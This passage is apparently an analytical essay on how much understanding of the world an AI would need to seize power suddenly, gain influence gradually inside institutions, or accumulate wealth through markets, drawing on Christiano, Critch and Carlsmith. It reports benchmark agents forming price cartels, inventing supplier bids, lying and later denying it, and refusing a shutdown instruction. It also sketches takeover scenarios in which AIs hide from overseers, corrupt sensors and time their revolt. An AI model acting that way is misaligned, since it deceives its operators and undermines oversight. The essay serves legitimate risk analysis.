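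Global awareness is still not strictly necessary for victory. An AI whose confidence rested on faulty reasoning might have an overwhelming lead anyway, and would still win. A large lead mainly removes the need for detail. The AI can know very little about a country's politics if it knows that the country has nothing that could stop it, but it must know this about every country and every rival AI.

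### Destroying and controlling

Causing mass harm requires less understanding than holding power for years. A ruler must get people to keep doing particular things and adjust as they adapt or resist. Someone who only wants to destroy doesn't need their cooperation, and many different outcomes would count as success. A system with deep knowledge of one dangerous technology might therefore do enormous damage without a usable model of any government, even if it gained no power.

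Killing people could also be fatal to an AI that still relied on them. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently provide. The AI in *AI 2027* kills only after it has enough robots to continue without human workers. Such an AI would have to know which jobs the robots could do, from mining to chip-making, and whether they could repair one another. This requires knowledge of engineering and logistics across the whole world economy, but very little knowledge of politics. The AI would need this knowledge even if it had a technical lead over human armies.

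If everyone were dead, the AI would have much less to predict. Bostrom argues that a patient singleton with no opponents would need only modest abilities to spread through much of the accessible universe. In Grace's summary of his view, human-level intelligence would be enough, and strength in only a few narrow areas might be too. An AI would therefore need far less social knowledge to keep control of an empty world than to govern a populated one.

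Before that, an AI has to overcome people who can still fight back. Astral Codex Ten predicts a period in which humans could do enough damage to make a fight not worthwhile for AIs, and predicts that this deterrent will fade as AIs take over more of the economy and perhaps the military. An AI planning to exterminate people would have to judge when the deterrent had faded enough. If it struck too early, it might kill a great many people and lose its own hardware.

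Broad knowledge is of little use without the ability to act on it. Someone gave ChaosGPT, an early agent built around the language model GPT-4, the goal of destroying the world. It searched the web for ways to get nuclear weapons, failed, and then tried to attract Twitter followers it might manipulate. GPT-4 could write at length about states and armies, but the agent had no workable way to influence them. Its failure is weak evidence of what a far more capable system could do with the same goal.

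An AI can begin a sudden takeover with only local awareness, and it may hide and improve itself for some time while understanding little beyond its developer. It needs global awareness by the time it openly tries to take control, unless it is lucky or people supply the understanding for it. With a large technical lead, it needs to understand people less well, but it must still recognise that lead and know what will keep its machines running afterwards. Testing AI systems for global awareness could warn developers of a competent takeover attempt, but it could miss an overconfident system with a poor model of the world, whose failed attempt might still do catastrophic harm.

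## How much must an AI understand to gain influence gradually inside institutions?

An AI that gains influence gradually does not have to seize most of its power, because people give it power in return for useful work. It can also make mistakes, since people will often correct them and keep using it. In this threat model, trial and error therefore seems to replace much of the understanding that a sudden takeover requires. The best-known version is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an alignment researcher who had run a team at OpenAI, thinks a surprise takeover by one powerful, malicious AI is probably not how things would go wrong. He describes a slower failure in two parts.

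### Christiano's story

Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether he has reached a good answer. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search a huge number of strategies for any goal that people can measure over short periods. Police forces would get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and investors would grow richer on paper while losing effective control over resources.

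For a while, people notice these failures and improve the measures. As the world becomes more complicated, improving them becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate that work too and give it its own measurable targets. Law enforcement might keep complaints low by suppressing them. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they are getting richer for a time. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

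Part II adds systems that seek influence. Training tests a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well, and Christiano expects it eventually to produce systems with "a detailed understanding of the world" that adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because good work would help it gain more responsibility. Favouring systems that seem honest would not remove it, since seeming honest would then be its best strategy.

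Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Influence is useful for many different goals, and only a narrow range of goals matches what the developers intended. But training changes successful policies gradually, so it might produce roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

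In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman gives a reason that depends less on what any system understands. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection will favour them unless people weed them out. This could explain how influence-seeking spreads through institutions, but it does little to show whether the systems could survive a government's attempt to remove them all. If they spread because offices liked their work, selection has not tested them against such an attempt.

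### Who works by trial and error?

Christiano said the systems in Part I also understand the world in detail. He was answering a question from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo, like many readers, had taken Part I to describe a disaster caused by narrow tools that make no plans of their own. People in Part I use trial and error, choosing systems by their results because they cannot see how the systems work, but the systems themselves understand what they are doing.

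According to a later comment, *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, the two parts differ in what the systems learn to pursue. The systems in Part I learn to produce high scores, which is not quite what people wanted, while those in Part II learn to seek influence and cooperate only until they can take control.

Christiano's story assumes that the systems have a lot of awareness, so it doesn't show whether systems with little could displace people. Ngo suggested that Facebook's news feed steers society towards political polarisation, at least weakly, without being an agent. Christiano replied that it steers the world about as much as a toaster steers it towards more toast. The feed happens to increase polarisation while it pursues short-term results, so improving the feed would not make it better at polarising people. To compete with human planning over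 decades, a system would need an ability that improves with scale, such as predicting distant consequences.

Ngo also doubted that training would produce systems that chase measurable goals for years. He argued that reducing reported crime over 100 minutes is very different from reducing it over ten years. He expected systems to learn a general habit of following instructions, and this habit would not favour measurable goals. Christiano thought developers would find ways to train systems on longer tasks, because the short versions are often useless. He also thought it was quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. Both were guessing about how training generalises. If Ngo is right about the short tasks, a system might become very good at satisfying the office that uses it without learning much about how its work affects the country.

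### Gaining ground

Suppose a health ministry introduces an AI adviser, trained on officials' ratings and recorded savings, to recommend suppliers of hospital equipment. It learns that the head of purchasing likes to see last year's price beside this year's and rarely opens the annexes. She approves most of its recommendations, so the ministry lets it draft contracts, then score bids, then check deliveries. After three years, most of the equipment budget passes through it. To gain this influence, the adviser needed to understand one department and its suppliers well, but it didn't need to understand parliament or the army.

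If the adviser wants influence, it must also know what would make officials replace it. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical AI called Alex that understands how its designers trained it and how they think. While humans are in control, Alex does best by always appearing safe, even if it sometimes secretly manipulates them. Local awareness is enough for this, as it is in the early stages of a sudden takeover. An adviser could gain influence with even less awareness if other ministries copied whichever advisers reported the largest savings.

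The ministry's own circumstances also protect the adviser. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that work is hard to take back from AI because people may have no comparably efficient alternative and may be unsure whether things are going well or badly. He accepts a comparison with bad employees, but imagines ten of them for every human being. An adviser in that position does not have to foresee every attempt at reform, since many would fail because nobody wants to pay for them.

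But an adviser with a purely local model is exposed to outsiders who rarely act, as the purchasing agent was to the competition authority. A national audit office might examine the ministry once in five years, or a journalist might ask why one firm wins every contract for ventilators. Either could end all the influence the adviser has gained.

Training an AI against misbehavior can make it safer, or it can teach it to misbehave more selectively. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), a talk, Christiano imagines an AI that breaks a server and receives a low reward for it. Training might teach it to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave only when nobody can penalize it, and he does not know which is more likely. A system that would settle for controlling its own computer for 30 seconds will get caught, which gives developers useful evidence. If they respond by training against each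 small incident, they could produce systems that hold back until a much larger attempt would work. Those systems would need to understand far more than the ones that got caught.

### Repairs that teach

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes this process across a whole economy. AI systems run factories, invest money and choose weapons. People can no longer evaluate the designs themselves, so they rely on the results. At first the failures are easy to understand. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

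People sensibly respond by penalising systems for reports that later prove false, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites. But each fix also changes what a system must predict to get a good score. A system running a factory that has to pass one audit needs a model of the auditors. Once later corrections count as well, it needs to predict what an investigator might find next year, and once many independent sensors watch the factory, it needs to know how they could contradict one another. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports this, since competence at longer and more varied goals requires a more accurate world model. The measures that stop crude cheating therefore push systems towards global awareness.

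Eventually the machinery becomes too complicated for anyone to check. People train AI watchdogs to warn them of problems, but the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and nobody can tell which stories are true. The systems then sabotage or destroy sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene. Their only goal is to prevent bad reports from ever arriving, but guaranteeing that means overcoming everyone who could rebuild the sensors. This is close to a full takeover and requires a comparable understanding of the world.

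Christiano also describes a variant in which the system has to do less at the moment of seizure. If the system cares only about the data that reaches its own copy, it can seize the machines it runs on and ignore the other sensors, though it would still have to keep people from taking those machines back. In another variant, the system has some unrelated goal, so it does not need to corrupt any sensors and only has to prevent people from reclaiming the resources it controls.

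In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and does not offer it as his main forecast. Its world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognisable in about three years. He thinks a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. The story resembles Andrew Critch's Production Web, in which automated companies gradually escape human control.

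### Turning against people

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking systems gain most by behaving well while society could still recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Once society could no longer recover, they may gain more by controlling what is left after a collapse. Christiano expects such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people are least able to respond.

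Suppose the health minister orders her staff to resume buying equipment by hand. If the adviser wants to resist, it has to judge whether anyone still knows how to do the work, and whether suppliers' systems would accept a purchase order that the adviser had not approved. It also has to predict whether the treasury, the courts and the police would support the minister. If it refuses too early, someone will switch it off. Its model of one department, which was good enough for years, is badly inadequate for making these predictions.

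Other AIs make the judgement harder. In his 2023 talk, Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup. Each system behaves if it expects the others to side with humans, because they would crush it otherwise, but it has reason to join a takeover if it expects the others to join. Suppose a takeover needs half of all the systems to succeed, and a system will join only if it thinks the chance of success is above 60%. It must then be more than 60% confident that half will join, while every other system is trying to make the same prediction.

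Ngo objected to this part of the story, arguing that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reasons to police one another. As an analogy, he said that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this does not make it likely to happen. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. He thought that today's leaders refrain mostly because a coup would not get them anything they want, whereas AI systems might expect humans to take back the AIs' influence unless they acted. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each AI had the power of a company and fairly easy if each had the power of a country.

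Their disagreement is about how power is distributed, which an AI would also have to know to defect deliberately and with good judgement. It could know less if it only reacted to other AIs. Suppose there are 100 systems, of which the first will defect alone, the second after seeing one defection, the third after seeing two, and so on. One defection then sets off all the rest, even if no system knows how many systems there are. But if the second system also waits for two defections, the revolt stops after the first. Systems with only local awareness could therefore start a general revolt, but they could not tell in advance whether the others would follow or they would be switched off.

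### A turn that no system plans

Christiano also describes a collapse that requires no recognition. A shock puts a few automated systems in conditions unlike their training conditions, and they fail. Their failures make the shock worse, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Frightened people make mistakes too, and the usual incentives stop working.

A cyberattack closes the ports in the ministry's country. A dozen ministries use advisers built on the same model, and none of the advisers has dealt with a halt in imports before. They all try to buy the same scarce goods from the same few suppliers. Prices jump, the treasury's fraud detector freezes the unusual payments, and suppliers stop delivering to hospitals. Each adviser may have understood its own department accurately just before the attack. None of them recognised an opportunity or decided to turn against anybody.

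Such a collapse is likely only if failures are correlated. Suppose a shock gives each of ten systems a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that at least eight fail is less than two in a billion. If all ten share a flaw that the shock exposes 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that all ten fail, even if they never communicate.

AI advisers in different ministries could easily share flaws. Training a leading model costs much more than running another copy, so many organisations would rather adapt an existing model than build their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements, because its failures are correlated. Ministries that each chose the best adviser on the market might therefore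 all fail at the same time.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Suggested causes include overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar training from human feedback. Some of the models' most confident forecasts may reflect answers that leaked into their training data, which complicates the comparison.

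Two models can agree often without sharing a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that they will agree more often than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even when nothing else connects them. Whether their agreement is too high therefore depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. For a ministry in a crisis, it may not matter much whether its systems share a flaw, since a situation that is hard for every system can make them all fail either way.

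Similar systems could also deliberately turn against humans at the same time without communicating. If several influence-seekers reason alike and all see that a war has begun, each might conclude that it is time to act. The forecasting result gives this idea only limited support, because it concerns shared mistakes, not shared goals. And systems that make the same mistakes might all overestimate their chances, turn too early and lose.

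### When an accident becomes a loss of control

At first, a correlated automation failure might look like any other breakdown of a complex system. Christiano thinks the main difference is that it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of. A failed power grid can also do enormous harm, but engineers can replace it without opposition from the grid itself.

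Commenters disagreed about what to call this, according to a LessWrong summary of the post and its discussion, which labels Part II "enemy action". One commenter objected that the AI does not hate anyone and that people would have accidentally trained it to seek influence. Another thought that accident and adversarial action are much the same here, because the accident is creating agents with different goals that then take people's resources. On either description, the cascade itself needs no strategic awareness, but something has to keep people from recovering afterward.

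To gain influence gradually, the ministry's adviser might need to understand only one rule and the people who apply it. During the port crisis, officials let it place orders without approval until stocks return to normal. If it merely malfunctions, they can shut it down afterwards and buy by hand, at considerable cost. But if it has learned that reports of normal stocks end its emergency authority, it may keep reporting shortages.

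If all twelve advisers do the same and the cabinet relies on their figures, it may extend the emergency for years even though no adviser understands the cabinet. Christiano describes a rich person whose instructions somehow lead to nothing and who can never find out whom to hold accountable. He also imagines military leaders who find that an order has been ignored and run into the same problem when they try to respond. Both cases resemble the gradual disempowerment that could happen without any influence-seeking system.

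Twelve AI advisers with only local awareness would still have little defence against a government that understood what was happening and cut the power to their data centres, because they would not anticipate this. But the government might hesitate if its hospitals could no longer get supplies without the advisers.

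## How much must an AI understand to accumulate resources through ordinary commerce?

In another threat model, an AI could buy what it needs with money it earns in ordinary markets, reinvesting the profits. Unlike the ministry's adviser, it doesn't need officials to grant it authority, and it can lose on hundreds of trades and still make a profit overall. It might also need less understanding than the adviser did, because prices already summarise much of what it would otherwise have to find out.

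### Trading on local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices let each person adjust to the rest of the world while knowing only a small part of it. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and manufacturers use less tin or look for substitutes. Most of them don't know which of these happened, and it makes no difference to what they should do. Hayek was arguing against central planning. He thought that knowledge of particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, is scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it.

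An AI can use prices in the same way. If a strike at a Peruvian mine makes tin expensive, the purchasing agent from the earlier example can switch to another metal without understanding Peruvian politics. Reinvesting profits takes little more understanding. To choose between a second warehouse and a faster lathe, the agent compares what each would cost and earn, and it can get most of those figures from markets.

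Hayek's argument works less well for a very large trader. A firm that buys 1% of the world's tin can treat the price as given, but if it buys 40%, the price largely reflects its own orders. Before ordering more, the firm has to predict how mines, competitors and governments will react. Even a small trader relies on more than the price of tin, since it expects its bank to honour its balance and a court to enforce its contracts, though it rarely has to think about either.

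### An economy that nobody steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how many such traders could together cause a loss of control. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single human or machine is the cause. In the Production Web story, companies adopt software that recommends profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, including the chief executive's, and companies that automate less fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Eventually they can operate without input from any company outside their network.

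Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. For a while, people enjoy cheap goods and rising share prices, but they understand the companies less and less. In the end, the companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air.

No company in this story has to understand the outcome. A cement maker that needs water can bid for it without knowing that the other bidders are farmers, or that people will go hungry if the farmers lose. The price system works much as Hayek described, and the water goes to whoever pays most. The pressure to produce is what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues whichever agents take part. If one cement maker left the water to the farmers, a competitor could take its customers.

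One objection is that the story works only if the individual companies are misaligned. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders would also automate, trade and produce efficiently, but it would spend the proceeds on what they wanted, presumably including water. Critch argues that systems serving different people can still harm everyone by interacting badly, as fishing crews can empty a sea that none of them owns. This argument is stronger for air than for farmland, which shareholders could buy and protect. That would not help people who own no shares and can no longer earn wages.

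The story also assumes that governments never act firmly enough to stop the Production Web, because so many people profit from it. Governments could tax the companies, ration water or close factories, and companies with purely local awareness would not foresee this. The Production Web therefore depends on social pressure to hold governments back, whereas an AI with a takeover plan would rely on its understanding of politics.

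### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Economists have tested how little a program must understand to gain at other people's expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm was designed to maximise its own profit over time, with later profits counting somewhat less. It chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of how profitable each next price would be, for a total of 3,375 estimates.

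The algorithms typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the old level over several rounds. Each had learned to make undercutting unprofitable without representing its rival as a competitor or having a concept of a customer.

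A typical simulation run took about 850,000 rounds, so two shops that changed prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half. The simulated market also stayed the same, which real markets rarely do. Evidence from petrol stations suggests that the effect can still occur outside a simulation. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

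Language models need far less practice, because they already know something about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents built on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and sales and wrote plans for later rounds. Within 300 rounds they settled on prices above the competitive level, without any suggestion that they collude. Reminding them that lower prices sell more goods brought prices down, but not to the competitive level. Their plans expressed concern about starting a price war, so they had some model of how a rival would respond, but they did not have to consider whether an antitrust authority might be watching.

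### From a failing fridge to a café

Setting prices is only part of running a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a very small shop for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits. It could search for suppliers, change prices, keep notes, talk to customers and pay Andon Labs an hourly fee for physical help.

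The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The model could state the relevant facts about its market but did not reliably use them in its plans, so it fell short even of local strategic awareness.

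Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines that took more than $14,000 in sales from over 500 users. None of the AI agents running them had yet made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the company. One agent held a "happy hour", pricing everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and estimated that filling the orders would have cost about $493,000. Another created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

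Andon Labs looked for power-seeking. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as a growing business would, but Andon Labs never saw one collect sensitive customer information or refuse to be shut down. These agents would sell a truck for a dollar, so their behavior is weak evidence of what more competent agents would do.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in December 2025 an agent running a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined itself financially. By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the machine at Anthropic ran so well that he doubted humans could do much better. Andon Labs' agents also ran a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*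 (Lichtenberg, 2026). An agent had advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, and the Swedish café had passed a labour inspection.

Petersson has an interest in describing his company's agents as successful, but one of them struggled in his own demonstration. About 25 Fortune journalists placed orders with it before a conference, and it lost track of several orders and rushed to buy everything the night before. Petersson also conceded that shops and cafés are harder to run than vending machines because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

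The agents running the vending machines had to understand suppliers and customers. The café's agent also had to understand labour law and inspectors, which went a step beyond buying and selling. But people still had much of the legal responsibility. In the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods do not depend on the agent's judgement alone.

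### Competing for a year

Simulations make it easier to compare models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It is told that its primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that only the final balance counts. It pays a daily fee of $2, finds wholesalers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand expensive refunds, so the agent has to judge whom to trust. It also has to estimate how price, season and weather affect sales.

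GPT-6 Astra earned the most, ending with an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 ended with $11,182. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. So the best agent multiplied its money about thirtyfold but made only roughly a quarter of what a skilled person might have. An agent evidently does not need to understand even its own market very well to accumulate money there.

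The Arena version puts several agents at one location, where they can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent's score depends only on its own balance. For Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions added a threat to shut down agents that made less profit, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on that model's system card. In an earlier Arena run that Futurism describes, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

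In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed against one another, each running a machine. The agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran which machine, because the models had human pseudonyms. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 earned $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, though some press reports attributed that figure to this kind of contest.

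TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a test in which models were told to make more money than the others. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Agents could report misconduct to management, but every report got the same automatic reply saying that someone might or might not act on it.

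Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, so a real company that joins a cartel has to predict when prosecutors might investigate and what evidence would persuade a court. The Arena had no working equivalent of this enforcement, so its agents never had to make such predictions. An agent might learn from these contests alone that price-fixing carries no penalty.

Later models behaved differently but were still not entirely honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but still lied to suppliers. In one run it paid $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier it was paying $1.00, which that supplier then matched. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and was the first GPT model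 Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

Cheating does not seem necessary for high profits. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that cheated less than its predecessors and also earned less. Neither comparison isolates the effect of honesty, because the models differ in many other ways.

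### Following instructions or seeking power

These agents all pursued money because their operators told them to, so raising prices or opening a second shop is roughly what the operators asked for and does not count as misaligned power-seeking.

The lies are harder to classify, because an agent can serve its operator's goal in a way its developer did not intend. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. Anthropic therefore presumably did not want the model to invent supplier bids, which makes the bids a plausible case of misalignment even though they served the goal in the prompt. But lying to save 35 cents on a soda gains an agent very little power.

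Claude Fable 5 came closer to a bid for power. In an example from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it planned to sell stock to a competitor to create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", which it expected would let it dictate his pricing. This is local strategic awareness, because the model predicted what it would gain from controlling someone else and planned to get that control. The plan was still a means to the profit it had been told to make, and would be familiar to many human wholesalers.

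An agent would give stronger evidence of misaligned power-seeking if it hid earnings from its owner, kept expanding after the owner told it to stop, or spent money to make itself hard to replace. The benchmark gives an agent little reason to do any of this, because it scores only the year-end balance. Anthropic suggests that more intelligent and autonomous AIs may eventually have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight.

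A refusal to shut down can also be ambiguous. Before the Fortune conference, a staff member told the agent to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. It had also refused to obey a forged letter on hotel notepaper. An owner would want a shop agent to ignore customers who order it to close, so the refusal would be worrying only if the order had come from Andon Labs.

### When wealth attracts attention

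Only so many people walk past a vending machine, so an AI running one could not repeat a thirtyfold return every year. Reinvesting everything at that rate would turn $500 into about $12 billion in five years. To keep growing, the AI would have to rent more sites, borrow money and enter other businesses. Each move would take it into a setting it knows less well and give more people a reason to notice it.

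Its wealth would also consist largely of claims that other people honour. A bank can freeze an account, and a land registry can refuse to record a sale. Legal systems generally do not let software own property in its own name, so the AI would need a company or a person to hold its assets. While the sums are small and it pays its taxes, the AI can rely on these institutions without intervening in them, but large holdings may give someone a reason to change the rules.

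Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert, heirs to a Texan oil fortune, and their partners bought so much silver that its price rose from about $6 an ounce in early 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980. The New York commodity exchange then restricted trading to orders that closed existing positions. By late March silver cost less than $11, and the brothers could not meet their brokers' demands for cash. They had understood how their buying would move the price, but badly misjudged how the exchange would respond.

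Governments can go much further than an exchange. In 2003 Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and head of the oil company Yukos, who had funded opposition parties. The next year the state auctioned off the company's main production unit over tax claims, which a better forecast of oil prices would not have prevented.

Confiscation can also remove everything at once, unlike a run of bad trades. Suppose an AI's holdings grow by 25% a year but face a 10% annual risk of total confiscation. Average holdings still rise by 12.5% a year and reach more than ten times their original value after 20 years, but there is an 88% chance that the AI has lost everything by then. A system that maximises average wealth might accept that risk, but one that needs its factories in year 20 has a strong reason to learn what leads governments to confiscate assets.

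Spreading the holdings across ten countries helps if the countries act independently. With the same annual risk in each, the AI has about a 73% chance of keeping something for 20 years. If all ten act together, the chance is 12%, the same as in one country. To tell whether they act independently, the AI must understand how the countries influence one another, which requires global awareness.

Some businesses become harder to shut down as they grow, because people depend on them. A government may hesitate to close a company that runs its ports, even if the company's AI has never modelled the government. But a government can often keep a business running and replace its owner. In 2008 the United States rescued the insurer AIG and took nearly 80% of its shares. This dependence protects an AI's control only if nobody else can run the business, or if the AI can disable it before anyone takes over.

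### Hiring the missing knowledge

A wealthy AI could pay lawyers and lobbyists to understand these things for it. Rich people often do this, and many know little about the laws that protect their fortunes. Hayek's argument supports this, since legal advice has a market price, just as tin does. Insurers also sell cover against expropriation, so a company can learn something about a country's politics from the premium. The AI would not have to reveal its plans. A law firm might see only a company with human directors asking ordinary questions about a merger.

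The AI could rely largely on hired experts while its problems resembled those of other companies. Lawyers know how regulators treat large employers because they have seen many cases, but they have no such experience of how a parliament would treat an AI that owned much of the economy. Insurers' premiums would not reflect that risk either.

The AI would also have to decide whose advice to trust. It can judge suppliers by their past deliveries, but governments seize companies too rarely for an adviser to build much of a track record of predicting seizures. If two law firms disagreed about whether a government would seize a port, the AI would need some understanding of that government to choose between them.

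Advisers might also expose their client. Lawyers are not allowed to knowingly help clients commit crimes, and in many countries they must report suspected money laundering. Suppose the AI relies on 20 people who know enough to expose it, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one exposes it is then about 33% in the first year and 87% within five years. The AI could reduce the risk by telling each adviser only a small part of the plan, but it would then have to combine their advice itself, which requires much of the understanding it was trying to buy.

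A trading AI and its human advisers could still be strategically aware together, like the components of Carlsmith's automated chief executive. The advisers would then supply the global awareness, and they might keep the money. The AI could replace them with AI lawyers and lobbyists, which might be less likely to go to the police, but then at least one AI system would need the broad political understanding that the original trader lacked.

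## What does the argument rest on if no AI is strategically aware?

A trading AI that hires lawyers and lobbyists still relies on their understanding of politics. In another group of threat models, no AI has to understand power or seek it, and people lose control because of how training, markets and governments work. These models need a substitute for strategic awareness, and how much of one depends on what awareness contributes to the usual argument.

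### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, plan towards objectives and are strategically aware.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
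4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% the following year. In 2021 he gave the first premise about 65%, which implies a chance of roughly 8% that the other five are all true if the first is.

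Strategic awareness appears by name only in the first premise, but it matters most for the third and fourth. There Carlsmith needs a reason to expect that a system with faulty objectives will seek power rather than misbehave in some other way. His reason is instrumental convergence, which applies only if the system's models let it recognise that power would serve its objective. A system without strategic awareness could not recognise this, even if more computing power, for example, would serve its objective very well.

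Removing strategic awareness makes the first premise easier to satisfy, since the systems need one fewer property. The second premise becomes weaker. People would still pay for capable planners, but Carlsmith thinks strategic awareness is a large part of what would make AI useful in business, politics and war. The third premise loses its main support. Faulty objectives would still cause faulty behaviour, as with the grid controller that neglects one town in a storm, but there would be no general reason for that behaviour to involve gaining power. Some systems might gain power by accident, as the purchasing agent did when managers raised its budget, so with some bad luck the fourth premise could still be true.

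The fifth premise loses the most support. Carlsmith observes that a system that isn't seeking more power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't defend its position when people intervene. He compares such a system to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. People should therefore be able to notice the problem and contain it before it threatens everyone. Only the sixth premise is unaffected, because it concerns how bad disempowerment would be, however it came about.

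Carlsmith says he would take substantial comfort from learning that systems with all three properties were not uniquely useful. He suggests that an economy might manage without them, since translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning, and factories often benefit from specialised machines. But his comfort depends on people noticing and correcting what goes wrong, and the threat models that don't involve strategic awareness mostly deny that people would do so.

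### Can training replace awareness?

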